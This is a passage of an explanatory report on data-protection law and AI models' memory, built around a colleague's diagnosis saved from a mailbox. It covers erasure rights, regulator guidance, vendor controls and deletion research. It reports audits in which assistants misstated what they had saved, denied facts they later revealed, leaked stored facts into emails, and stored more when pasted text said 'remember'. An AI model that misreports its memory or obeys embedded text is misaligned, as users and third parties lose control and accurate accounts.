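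A controller can refuse if it needs the data for one of five reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or a public task
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- legal claims

The employer may have a duty to keep some business correspondence, which could justify keeping the email. It would find it hard to justify keeping the assistant's note paraphrasing the email on the same grounds. If the employer erases the note, Article 19 also requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. So if the agent sent Daniel's message to the outside service that extracted the invoice amounts, the employer should tell that service about the erasure.

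Article 17 also obliges the controller to erase data when one of the grounds applies, whether or not Daniel asks. In a 2024 case about the Újpest district of Budapest, the Court of Justice held that a data protection authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if the person concerned has made no request. This includes data the controller got from someone else. An authority that inspected Ruth's employer could therefore protect Daniel before he had heard of the note.

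During 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts. They received answers from 764 controllers and rated overall compliance as "average". According to the EDPB, many organisations had trouble setting retention periods and deleting data from backups, and some responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data with methods that didn't work well. The EDPB is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

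The exercise covered organisations of all kinds, so its results are only weak evidence about AI companies. They may also make controllers look better than they are, since some authorities contacted thousands of controllers and the results come from those that replied. Still, many organisations find it hard to erase data even from an ordinary customer database, which has labelled fields. An assistant's memory is probably harder to clear, because it is full of free text about people whom nobody has registered.

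### The Spanish guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents' memory is the February 2026 guidance from AEPD, the Spanish data-protection authority. It is for organisations and excludes domestic use, so it applies more clearly to Ruth's employer than to Ruth at home. Under the guidance, an agent is a means of processing data, never a purpose in itself, so the agent's need for data is a justification only if the task also requires it.

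The guidance illustrates minimisation with an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on an event's guest list. The organisation could download and search the whole list, which would process every other guest's data. It could instead ask the organiser whether that employee is invited, or use a "zero-knowledge" method, which proves the answer without revealing the list. The guidance points out that the same choice exists if a person does the checking. In the invoice example, the employer could have the mail system return only messages with an amount and a due date, so that the agent never receives the rest. This wouldn't always work, but an organisation that never considered it would find it hard to argue that reading everything was necessary.

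The guidance also applies data minimisation to each step of a task. An agent that checks the spelling of an email doesn't need the recipient's name, and one that sends the email doesn't need to analyse its contents.

The AEPD specifically warns about access to emails and meeting minutes, because they contain details of people who are not a legitimate object of the task. Memory and logs may then hold data on people who, in the guidance's English translation, "should not be data subject". Daniel is one of these people, but the organisation must still be able to honour his rights, and must build in that ability from the start. A company that can search its agent's memory only by user account would not find Daniel's data unless it already knew to look under Ruth's account.

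The guidance then proposes several controls on memory:

- **Compartments.** An organisation can divide memory by task, by case and by user. A note from the invoice search would then not load when Ruth drafts a reference. The separation can be physical or logical, or it can rely on labels, which is presumably the weakest version.
- **Strict retention periods.** Each category of data and each component of the system gets its own deadline, with a procedure for deletion.
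- **Cleaning.** Software removes outdated or unused entries and credentials nobody needs, and can force users or administrators to carry out periodic clear-outs.
- **Switching storage off.** Long-term memory can be off by default, or users can turn it off. An organisation can also disable it only for risky steps.
- **Little or no content in component logs.** The language model's own log records where a request came from and what type it was, and leaves out the text.

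Turning off storage during risky steps suits the mailbox best, because it would enforce a rule against saving anything from opened messages. AEPD says in a footnote that deactivating memory differs from prompting the system to disregard what it has stored. Such a prompt would only suppress Daniel's diagnosis, which would remain in storage.

The other measures leave some data in place. Compartments limit who sees the note but don't delete it. The rule for component logs allows the organisation to record content in a separate log for each task, so Daniel's email could remain there, though only in one place under the employer's control and not in a pool shared by every task. Under the guidance, no particular measure is compulsory, but organisations should choose measures based on evidence and not add them for show.

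### The UK report

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the ICO says the report is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations". An employer would not break any rule by ignoring the report, but the underlying law is binding.

The ICO's concerns are much like the Spanish ones. They include agents that process more information than their instructions require, and unintended use or inference of special category data. One of its examples of poor implementation is connecting an agent to databases that its task doesn't require. According to the report's chapter on risks, this happens because people give a language model much looser instructions than a programmer would write, so the system has to guess what they want. Ruth, for example, asked for an invoice but didn't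 say which messages to leave alone. The ICO warns that wrong guesses may harm third parties as well as users.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) highlights another danger identified in the report, that a model's invented details can become embedded in a system and spread as the system reuses its stored data. If the assistant wrongly recorded that Daniel was leaving the firm, the mistake could appear in every later plan for his team. Accuracy is a separate principle of the GDPR, and it gives Daniel a reason to want access even to notes that aren't sensitive.

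The ICO is more hopeful than this list suggests. It thinks agents could help people manage their privacy. Its main early finding is that a system's design affects how the law applies and how people exercise their rights.

### The Digital Omnibus has not changed these rules yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The package wasn't law as of early December 2026, so Articles 5, 9, 15, 17 and 25 of the GDPR still apply unchanged. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they can't negotiate the final text until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that this was due in February. Parliament's talks have since paused because of a split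 in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

Two of the proposed changes would matter to Daniel. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information might not count as personal for a company that can't itself identify the person. A provider could then have argued that "Ruth's colleague Daniel" isn't personal data because it can't tell who Daniel is. The member states rejected this change, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

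The other change concerns sensitive data that end up in an AI system unintentionally, which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes as "incidentally or residually present". A new exception in Article 9 would cover the development and operation of AI systems, under conditions reproduced in a position paper by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026). The controller must take measures to avoid collecting such data and must remove any it finds in the training data or the system itself. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller may keep the data but must protect them from use in outputs and from access by third parties (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026).

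This would write the difference between erasure and suppression into European law. A saved note is usually easy to delete, so the provider would have to erase Daniel's. If his diagnosis were in a model's weights, the provider could argue that suppression was enough. The duty would start only when the controller identifies the data, which gives a company some reason not to search thoroughly.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal lets sensitive data remain in AI systems. EAIF (2026), an AI industry association, supports the exception but calls the duty to detect and remove sensitive data a "structural paradox", because detecting the data is itself processing. Any filter on Ruth's mailbox would face this problem, but a sensible law can allow the filter to process sensitive data briefly to keep it from being stored long-term. The member states have added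 their own safeguards for sensitive data, so the final wording may differ.

### When the agent belongs to a private user

Suppose now that Ruth pays for the assistant herself and connects it to her private mailbox, and that Daniel has written to her there as a friend. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so he has no claim against her under data-protection law if she keeps his letter in a drawer or writes about his illness in her diary.

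The household exemption is narrower than it sounds. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up a web page about her fellow volunteers, which said that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that publishing this on the internet, where anyone could read it, was not a household activity, and that the information about the injury was health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed a public street. Ruth probably loses the exemption too if she uses her private assistant on her work mailbox, and if this breaks her employer's rules, she may become a controller herself.

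The provider isn't exempt even when Ruth is. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. It remains unclear whether the provider is a controller or Ruth's processor. The duty to erase falls on controllers, so if Ruth is exempt and the provider is only her processor, Daniel can't demand erasure from anyone.

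The provider is probably a controller for notes its software saves without being asked. The provider decides what the software saves and for how long, which amounts to deciding why and how to process the data. OpenAI and Anthropic also name Irish subsidiaries as the controllers for their consumer services in the EU.

The Court of Justice has been willing to treat companies as controllers of information that users supply about others. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the online marketplace was a controller too, and had to check for sensitive data before publishing. The comparison with an assistant's private notes isn't exact, because a private note is less harmful than a public advertisement. But in one respect the case for treating the assistant's provider as a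 controller is stronger, because the assistant writes its own notes, while the marketplace left the wording to the advertiser.

### How Daniel could find out

Article 14 requires a controller that gets data from someone other than the person concerned to tell that person, normally within a month. There is an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider would rely on it, because millions of mailboxes contain the names of many more millions of people, often only their first names. A notice to Daniel would also reveal that Ruth uses the assistant and has connected her mail to it.

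In practice he would learn of the note if Ruth told him, if a draft revealed it, or if the provider suffered a serious data breach and notified the people affected. Otherwise he would have to suspect something and make an access request.

This could work against an employer. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people can normally demand the names of the recipients of their data, so Daniel could learn that his employer had passed his email to an AI company. In *Pankki S* the same year, it held that a bank customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, though not usually which employees had done so. A log showing that the agent opened his message at 10:42 would help Daniel, even if it contained none of the text.

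The request is much harder to answer when it goes to the provider of a private assistant. Daniel has no account, and the note may identify him only as Ruth's colleague. Article 11 excuses a controller that can't identify the person, unless he supplies more information. He would have to name Ruth, and the company would then have to search her memories on his behalf. It has good reason to hesitate, because an abusive former partner could make the same request to find out what a woman has told her assistant about him. Under Article 15, the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the company could properly withhold some or all of her notes.

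Alternatively, Daniel could ask for deletion without seeing anything. The provider could search Ruth's memory for health information about him, delete what its software had saved without her asking, and give him the same reply whether or not it found any. This would intrude less on Ruth's privacy, though Daniel would have to trust the provider. This approach wouldn't suit notes Ruth had asked for, because a stranger could then erase things she needs.

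### If Ruth wants to keep the note

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to remember Daniel's illness because she wants to cook for him on treatment days. The law gives her wish some weight. A controller may rely on legitimate interests, including those of a third party such as Ruth, if Daniel's rights don't outweigh them. The right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression and information.

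But legitimate interests are a ground for processing ordinary data and don't lift the ban in Article 9. On a strict reading, the provider needs Daniel's explicit consent to store his diagnosis, whatever Ruth wants. A note that he was in debt is ordinary data, so the provider could weigh Ruth's interests against his and might decide in her favor.

The strict reading is too broad, since it would seem to forbid an email company from even storing the message Daniel sent, which email companies routinely do. One solution is to ask who chose to keep the information. When Ruth stores an email or tells the assistant to save a note, the company is acting much like a supplier of filing cabinets, and there is a good case for calling it her processor. When the software saves the diagnosis without being told to, the company has made the choice and should be answerable to Daniel for it. Under this approach,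 Daniel has no legal claim over the note Ruth asked for, just as he would have none over her diary, unless the company uses the note for its own purposes, such as training a model.

No court has made this distinction for assistants, and a judge could reasonably reject it. Unlike a diary, an assistant can write references. Article 18 may let Daniel have the use of the data restricted while a dispute lasts.

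### California and Brazil

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information, but only information the business collected from them. The assistant collected Daniel's diagnosis from Ruth's mailbox, so he generally has no right to have it deleted. Ruth can have her own disclosures deleted, subject to exceptions for security, legal obligations and some internal uses, among others. But the right to know what a business holds covers information about a person from any source, so Daniel could get a copy of the note and still be unable to have it deleted.

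The state has addressed this gap only for data brokers, businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Under its Delete Act, a resident can send a single deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. A provider that keeps Daniel's diagnosis but doesn't sell it isn't a broker. A separate law, in force since 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, so a provider can't claim that an assistant's memory is exempt because of its format.

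Brazil's general data protection law is closer to Europe's. Article 18 lets people demand the anonymisation, blocking or deletion of data that are unnecessary, excessive or processed in breach of the law. The note about Daniel fits this description almost perfectly, because he would only have to show that the task didn't need it. But the company may choose to block the note instead of deleting it, which only suppresses it.

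| | European Union | California | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind Ruth as a private user? | No, if her use is purely personal | No, it binds businesses above certain thresholds | No, if her use is private and not for profit |
| Can Daniel ask a company what it holds about him? | Yes, within the limits of other people's rights | Yes, if the law covers the company | Yes |
| Can he demand deletion of a note taken from Ruth's mailbox? | Usually, if the company is a controller | Generally not | Yes, though the company may block or anonymise it |

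### No ruling on an assistant's memory

No data protection authority or court appears to have published a decision about a note saved in an assistant's memory. The best-known complaints about chatbots are instead about what a model produces from its training. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. In 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children.

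Both people could discover the problem because anyone can ask ChatGPT about a named person. Daniel can't discover the note this way, since it appears only in Ruth's account. We would therefore expect few or no complaints even if such notes were common. The first case may well come from an employee who sees a colleague's draft, or from an authority that inspects a workplace agent on its own initiative.

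## What can users inspect and delete, and do the controls work?

Daniel may have legal rights over the note about his illness, but Ruth can find it much more easily because it is in her account. For the controls to work, she has to think to look, the product has to show her the note, and deleting it has to stop the assistant from using it. AI companies describe these controls in their help pages, and researchers have recently tested some of them.

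### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a help page about memory. Anthropic also has *Use incognito chats*, which gives the rules for Claude's version of a temporary chat, and *How long do you store my data?*, which gives the deletion periods for personal accounts. Google's information is more scattered. Its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* confirms that memory is on by default, its *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to delete a saved item, and PYMNTS's *Google’s Gemini App Can Now Remember or Forget Past Conversations* reports the rules for temporary chats. Jarin and colleagues describe the controls of Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika only as far as their audit required, so the last two rows have gaps.

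| | Is memory on by default? | What can the user see? | Can the user delete one item? | What does a temporary chat do? | How long can data remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | A summary that may omit details, or an older list of separate notes | Yes, where the account has the control | Creates no memories, but can use existing ones | Up to 30 days for temporary chats and for logs of deleted memories |
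| Claude | Yes on personal plans | A list of topics | Yes | Neither uses nor creates memories | Up to 30 days for deleted chats; 30 days for incognito chats |
| Gemini | Yes | Saved items and past chats | Yes | Stays out of personalisation and training | 72 hours for temporary chats |
| Copilot | Yes | A memory page | Yes, for chats | – | – |
| Replika | Yes | A memory page | – | – | – |

Claude offers the fullest view, if its settings work as Anthropic describes. Anthropic says the settings list everything Claude remembers, and Ruth can open, edit or delete each topic. She can turn on the sensitive topics that Claude leaves out by default, and if she later turns them off, Claude removes the ones it has saved. Claude won't save a few things, including government ID numbers and criminal history, even if she asks.

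OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory summary a "high-level view" and says it may leave out details. Ruth could read a paragraph about her job and her holiday plans, see nothing about Daniel, and wrongly conclude that the assistant has stored nothing about him. Some users can switch back to the older list of separate notes. Zaman and Hoque report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) that the summary had become the default by September 2026. As far as they could tell, the downloadable file no longer included the individual notes either. Google (2026) also lists a "Memory summary" setting for Gemini.

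ChatGPT does give Ruth another chance to notice, because it may list sources under an answer that uses personal context. If Daniel's email had contributed to the holiday rota, Ruth might find it listed there and be able to open it. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

Temporary chats work best for people who know in advance that they will discuss something private. Ruth only wanted an invoice, so she had no reason to start one. Temporary chats can also still use some saved information. In ChatGPT, they can draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. Claude's incognito chat doesn't use memory but can still read the preferences in a user's profile.

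The deletion periods have exceptions, some of which last for years. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. It keeps data connected with feedback for five years, so a thumbs-up on the invoice search could remain after the chat is deleted. Google (2025) said in an earlier version of its privacy page that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A court order can extend any of these periods.

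### Why deleting a chat may not be enough

Suppose ChatGPT saved "Ruth's colleague Daniel has cancer" during the invoice search, and Ruth deletes that chat. The note stays, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from conversations. If she deletes the note but keeps the chat, ChatGPT can still use the chat when it searches her history. Turning memory off doesn't delete the chat, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

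Disconnecting Gmail stops the assistant from opening more of Ruth's mail but leaves the conversations that have already used it. Memory can also draw on Gmail while it stays connected. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to check the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps. For Ruth, removing a fact from connected apps means disconnecting her mailbox or deleting an email she may want to keep.

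Claude has recently become more like ChatGPT in this respect. The older version of its memory rebuilt a summary every 24 hours, so the contents of a deleted conversation dropped out of the next summary. The current version saves separate topics during a chat, and these remain after the user deletes the chat. This suits someone who clears out old chats but wants Claude to remember the name of their accountant. But people used to the older version may not realise that deleting a chat no longer removes what Claude saved from it.

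A provider could fix much of this by asking users who delete a chat whether to delete the memories that came from it too. This seems feasible, because Dash and colleagues matched memories to messages using only the users' own data files.

### Who writes the notes

People are unlikely to check a list if they don't know that anything is being added to it, and Dash and colleagues found that users had not requested 96% of the notes in the study. The researchers classed only 28% of the notes as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, but 91% of participants had at least one note with personal data and 54% had at least one with special category data.

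The 28% is probably too low as a legal estimate, because under European law even "User prefers short answers" is personal data if it is attached to Ruth's account. The figure is better understood as the share of notes that contain an obvious personal detail, such as a name or an occupation.

Most of the notes were reasonably faithful. A language model classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written, and another 14% as following logically from it. The rest had weak support or none. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", for example, ChatGPT guessed, reasonably, that the user likes Nirvana and saved that as a note. Other notes probably came from uploaded files, which the classifying model didn't have access to, so they looked unsupported. This matters for Daniel because it suggests that notes can draw on documents as well as on what users type.

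Dash and colleagues studied a small, unusual sample of 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use, which excluded occasional users. Nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and almost three-quarters were men.

Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same thing in a larger study. Of 7,051 notes collected in February 2026 from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 95.4% were saved without an explicit request. Their search for such requests also covered phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. So the result doesn't depend on one small group of Western users, though both studies relied on the wording of messages and looked at the older kind of saved memory.

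Zaman and Hoque's figures on health need more careful reading. They report that 41% of the notes disclosed health information, but in 62% of those notes the main disclosure was something like the user's age, gender or occupation. The model that labelled the notes also gave 82% of all the notes its lowest risk score, meant for text with no personal health data, so by that measure about 18% contained any. They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest health details, but the two highest risk levels made up about 3.6% of both the notes and the conversations.

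Saved notes can become outdated. When someone asks about a cough, the assistant saves a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may be gone in two weeks, but the note stays until someone deletes it.

Users may have wanted some of the notes they didn't request, but neither study asked its participants whether they did. Users can only object to notes they know about, and when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT sometimes saved something without showing the "memory updated" message.

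### An audit of five assistants

Donated histories show what an assistant saved, but not whether it would still know a fact after the user deleted it. Jarin and colleagues tested this in FORGETMENOT, published in November 2026. They invented two people and gave each of them values for 83 attributes, from a credit score to a history of drug use. They then opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and ran about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026. The test had four stages:

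1. The invented person told the assistant the facts. In one version, they came up in the course of ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and the person never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the person pasted in text that contained the facts along with words such as "remember", and then asked for help with the text.
2. The researchers questioned the assistant with all its memory in place.
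3. They deleted the chats, kept the saved memory, and asked again.
4. They deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours, and asked again.

They read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute separately. They also tried to draw out facts indirectly, for example by requesting a document that required them, or by starting a sentence and demanding that the assistant finish it within 60 seconds. A language model scored the answers, and it was right on 99% of a sample of 500 that two people had also labelled.

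The third stage shows how much of the saved memory a user can see. These are the shares of the 83 attributes that each method turned up after the ordinary conversations:

| | On the memory page | In answer to a general question | In answer to specific questions | By any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
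| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

On average, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. For Claude the difference was zero, but the page was still missing at least five attributes. It showed 21, while the three methods together found 26.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Deleted chats can take time to disappear from a company's systems, so some of the answers may have come from chats the researchers had only just deleted. OpenAI also admits its summary is incomplete. Even so, Ruth would still see a page that leaves out things the assistant can bring up.

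She would do better to ask about Daniel by name, though a "no" wouldn't prove that the information is gone. When asked directly, Copilot replied that it didn't know one invented user's date of birth, then gave it in response to an indirect prompt. Asking could also save the secret again if Ruth types "Do you remember that Daniel has cancer?" into an ordinary chat. To avoid that in ChatGPT, she could start a temporary chat with existing memories switched on and ask, "What do you know about my colleague Daniel?" Claude's incognito chats can't read its memory, so in Claude she would have to go through the list of topics.

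### What came back after deletion

Deletion reduced what the assistants revealed, but all of them still revealed some deleted facts. Averaged over both versions of the test and both direct and indirect questions, the share of answers that revealed a deleted fact was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT brought up a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, an estrangement from parents and the approval of a work visa. Replika brought up self-harm.

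Which assistant does worst depends on the averaging method. Jarin and colleagues used one type of direct question and three types of indirect prompt, but gave the direct questions half the weight in the average. If all four types count equally, ChatGPT's figure falls to about 13%, and Replika becomes the worst at about 15%.

Results from the direct questions can be compared with those from the third stage, when the chats were gone but the saved memory remained. Replika's figures for that stage are inferred from the averages for all five assistants.

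| | Ordinary conversations: memory kept | Ordinary conversations: all deleted | Pasted text: memory kept | Pasted text: all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

In Copilot, deletion did almost nothing after the ordinary conversations but worked nearly perfectly after the pasted text. We would expect a consistent fault to show up in both, so a delay on Microsoft's side or a missed step in one round of the test seems more likely. With only two invented people in the test, a single slip could change the averages a lot.

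The deletion process differed between products. For Claude, the researchers deleted all the chats and then the memory entries. Google's instructions mention an option to delete all of Gemini's memories, but it wasn't available, so the researchers could only delete the chats, as they had already done in the third stage. Yet Gemini's answers revealed much less in the fourth stage. The passing of time may explain this better than anything the researchers did differently.

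For ChatGPT, the researchers used the buttons that delete all chats and all saved memories. They don't mention clearing the memory summary or turning off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats. OpenAI treats these as separate controls and says that deleting what the system learned from old chats may take up to 30 days after a user turns that setting off. The free accounts may not have had all these controls in June and July, but some of the facts that came back could have been stored somewhere the researchers hadn't cleared. Most users would probably make the same mistake, so this would be a design fault even if each button did exactly what OpenAI says.

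The 48-hour wait also limits what the audit can establish. Jarin and colleagues chose it because companies say that deletions take time to spread through their systems. But if a fact comes back on the second day, the company may have failed to delete it or may simply not have finished. A second round of questions after 31 days would have helped to separate the two, at least for ChatGPT and Claude. (Why deletion can fail altogether is a technical question.)

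The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. Jarin and colleagues don't report putting the same questions to accounts that had never been told the facts. Instead, they relied on unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. This works well for ulcerative colitis but badly for gender or relationship status, which have only a few likely answers, and some indirect prompts may have hinted at the right one. Blank accounts would have shown how often the assistants guess correctly, and the researchers could have subtracted that rate from their results.

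Lucky guesses can't easily explain all the specific medical and family details, so the audit is good evidence that some facts survived two days after deletion. It is much weaker evidence for the exact percentages or for a ranking of the companies. Jarin and colleagues report that none of the five companies responded. Responses might have cleared up the results for Copilot and ChatGPT.

### Pasted text and outgoing emails

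The pasted text was meant to imitate an everyday accident. Someone copies an email into an assistant to get help with a reply, and the email contains the word "remember". Daniel, for example, could easily have written, "Please remember that nobody else here knows." The assistant may treat this as an instruction from the user.

Four of the five assistants stored more of the 83 attributes from the pasted text than from ordinary conversations. Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%, Gemini's from 33.7% to 44.6% and ChatGPT's from 80.7% to 84.3%. The published averages imply that Replika's share fell by about 12 percentage points. Claude stored none of the identifying details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the ordinary conversations but half of them from the pasted text.

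The word "remember" may not be the only cause. The pasted text put the facts close together, while the ordinary conversations scattered them over 10 to 14 exchanges with typing errors and unfinished sentences. Jarin and colleagues don't report a test of the same pasted text without the memory words. In a smaller trial with 12 attributes, most of the assistants stored more from pasted text than when the user asked them to remember one fact at a time, which suggests that the format matters too.

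What an assistant said it had saved was a poor guide to what was in its memory. With the pasted text, Gemini acknowledged saving the facts in 82% of attempts, but the researchers later found only 45% of the attributes in its memory. Claude acknowledged saving them in 21% of attempts, but the researchers later found 47% of the attributes.

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could leave the account. They gave Gemini access to email, prompted it to write to someone outside, and counted a leak if the message contained a fact that hadn't come up in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage. Only about 10% of the identifying details leaked.

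The researchers chose prompts that might draw the facts out, so this wasn't a test of normal use. They hadn't deleted anything first, and they tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't send emails by themselves in the experiments. All the facts were about the account holder, so the trial doesn't show how Gemini would treat a colleague's illness. It does show why a leftover note is more dangerous in an agent that can send messages. If ChatGPT puts Daniel's illness into a draft, Ruth can remove it before anyone else reads it, but she can't take back an email an agent has already sent to the whole office.

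### What users believe and want

Zaman and Hoque say most users think that what they disclose stays within one chat, citing interviews that Zhiping Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. That belief may have been mostly right at the time, since memory features were only just arriving, but it is now wrong for anyone who has kept the default settings. Jarin and colleagues cite more recent complaints that deleted facts came back and that the system stored more than it showed. Some of these complaints come from a 2026 study of people's experiences with ChatGPT's memory. They are consistent with the audit, but we can't tell from them how many users have had the problem.

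There is less evidence about what people want. In Dash and colleagues' sample, 25 people had asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something at least once. The others may have been happy with what it saved, or may not have known they could ask.

Researchers have proposed controls that would demand less vigilance from users. Zaman and Hoque suggest a short notice in the chat whenever the assistant saves something about health, with buttons to undo or edit it. Claude already shows a notice when it saves a sensitive topic, but only to users who have allowed it to save such topics. Zaman and Hoque also suggest letting people allow memory for some subjects and block it for others, so that an assistant could learn someone's writing style without remembering their medical questions.

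Dash and colleagues built a tool that acts earlier. Before the user sends a message, it predicts what ChatGPT would save and suggests a less personal wording, such as turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a test on about 36 messages, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the user, and the researchers judged the answers just as useful in about 90% of cases. The tool could turn Ruth's question about supporting a colleague through chemotherapy into a general one about how people can help. But it only covers what Ruth types, and Daniel's news first reached the assistant through an email she didn't know it would open.

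These proposals all leave the decision with the account holder. Researchers could test whether that is enough by showing account holders their saved notes and asking which ones they would have approved. They could then ask the friends and colleagues named in those notes the same question.

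## Why is a fact hard to remove from an assistant's memory?

When Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and saved memories of their invented users, some of the facts still came back two days later. Slow deletion may explain part of that, but a fact can also survive a deletion that works as intended. The assistant may have copied the fact into other records, or other records may let someone work it out without stating it. Software can keep track of copies so that they can be deleted too, but this doesn't stop anyone from inferring the fact from the records that remain.

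### How a fact spreads through a conversation

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a conversation with Google's Gemini from August 2026. A user said they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris and asked for help with a job application that included a question about their preferred city. Gemini wrote that it was Paris. It could still read its own replies about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre.

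ChatGPT and Copilot failed in simpler ways. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up again in the next exchange. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and told the assistant to forget it. Copilot said it would not retain the fact but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen.

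Ohrimenko's explanation starts with the context window. Before each reply, the model reads a set of messages, and any of them can affect what it writes. A message m "taints" a reply if the model read m before writing it. It also taints the reply indirectly if the model read an earlier reply that m had already tainted, and so on through any number of steps. To delete m properly, the software has to delete m and everything it taints, a set that Ohrimenko calls Dep(m):

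Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

In Ohrimenko's worked example, the user's messages have odd numbers and the model's replies have even ones. Message 1 is "I live in Paris", and message 2 acknowledges it. Suppose the model reads only the messages relevant to each question:

| Reply | What the model read | Does message 1 taint it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
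| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Deleting message 1 therefore means deleting 2, 4 and 8 as well. A search for "Paris" would find messages 1 and 2 but miss 4 and 8, from which a reader could still deduce the city.

If the model read the whole conversation before each reply, message 1 would taint reply 6 too. Reading only the latest messages doesn't help. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five messages, so it can't see message 1 when it writes message 8. It still mentions the user's location because it has read message 4, which it wrote when it could still see message 1.

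### Keeping track of the copies

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits the spread by giving the model less text. For each question, it retrieves up to five earlier messages that are close in meaning. It records which ones it used in a graph, with an arrow from each message to every reply that used it. When the user deletes a message, the software follows the arrows and removes everything they lead to.

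Ohrimenko tested this with 100 invented people, each of whom told the assistant ten facts and later asked it to forget one. With two small OpenAI models, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts. DeLLM answered 2.5% with both models, only slightly more than a model with no memory. It still answered almost every question about the facts the users had kept.

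The ordinary assistant was a weak baseline because it could not delete anything, and the request to forget was just another message in its context. On a second collection of facts, one model answered more questions correctly after the request (95%) than before it (89%), possibly because the request had repeated the fact.

A fairer comparison is with a method that deleted every message similar enough in meaning to the deletion request. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a similarity threshold so low that the assistant could then answer only about 26% of questions about the facts it was supposed to keep.

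DeLLM has drawbacks too. On a set of long human conversations, it answered 79% of questions correctly with one model, compared with 84% for an assistant that could read everything, though it did better than that assistant on longer, more factual material. Ohrimenko's definition also lets the software mark messages as unavailable to the model instead of wiping them, which would be suppression rather than erasure.

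The arrows lead only to the model's replies. If a user writes "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine, neither message came from the other, so no arrow connects them. Ohrimenko acknowledges this gap and suggests searching more loosely for related messages, at the risk of deleting too many.

### Clues that never state the secret

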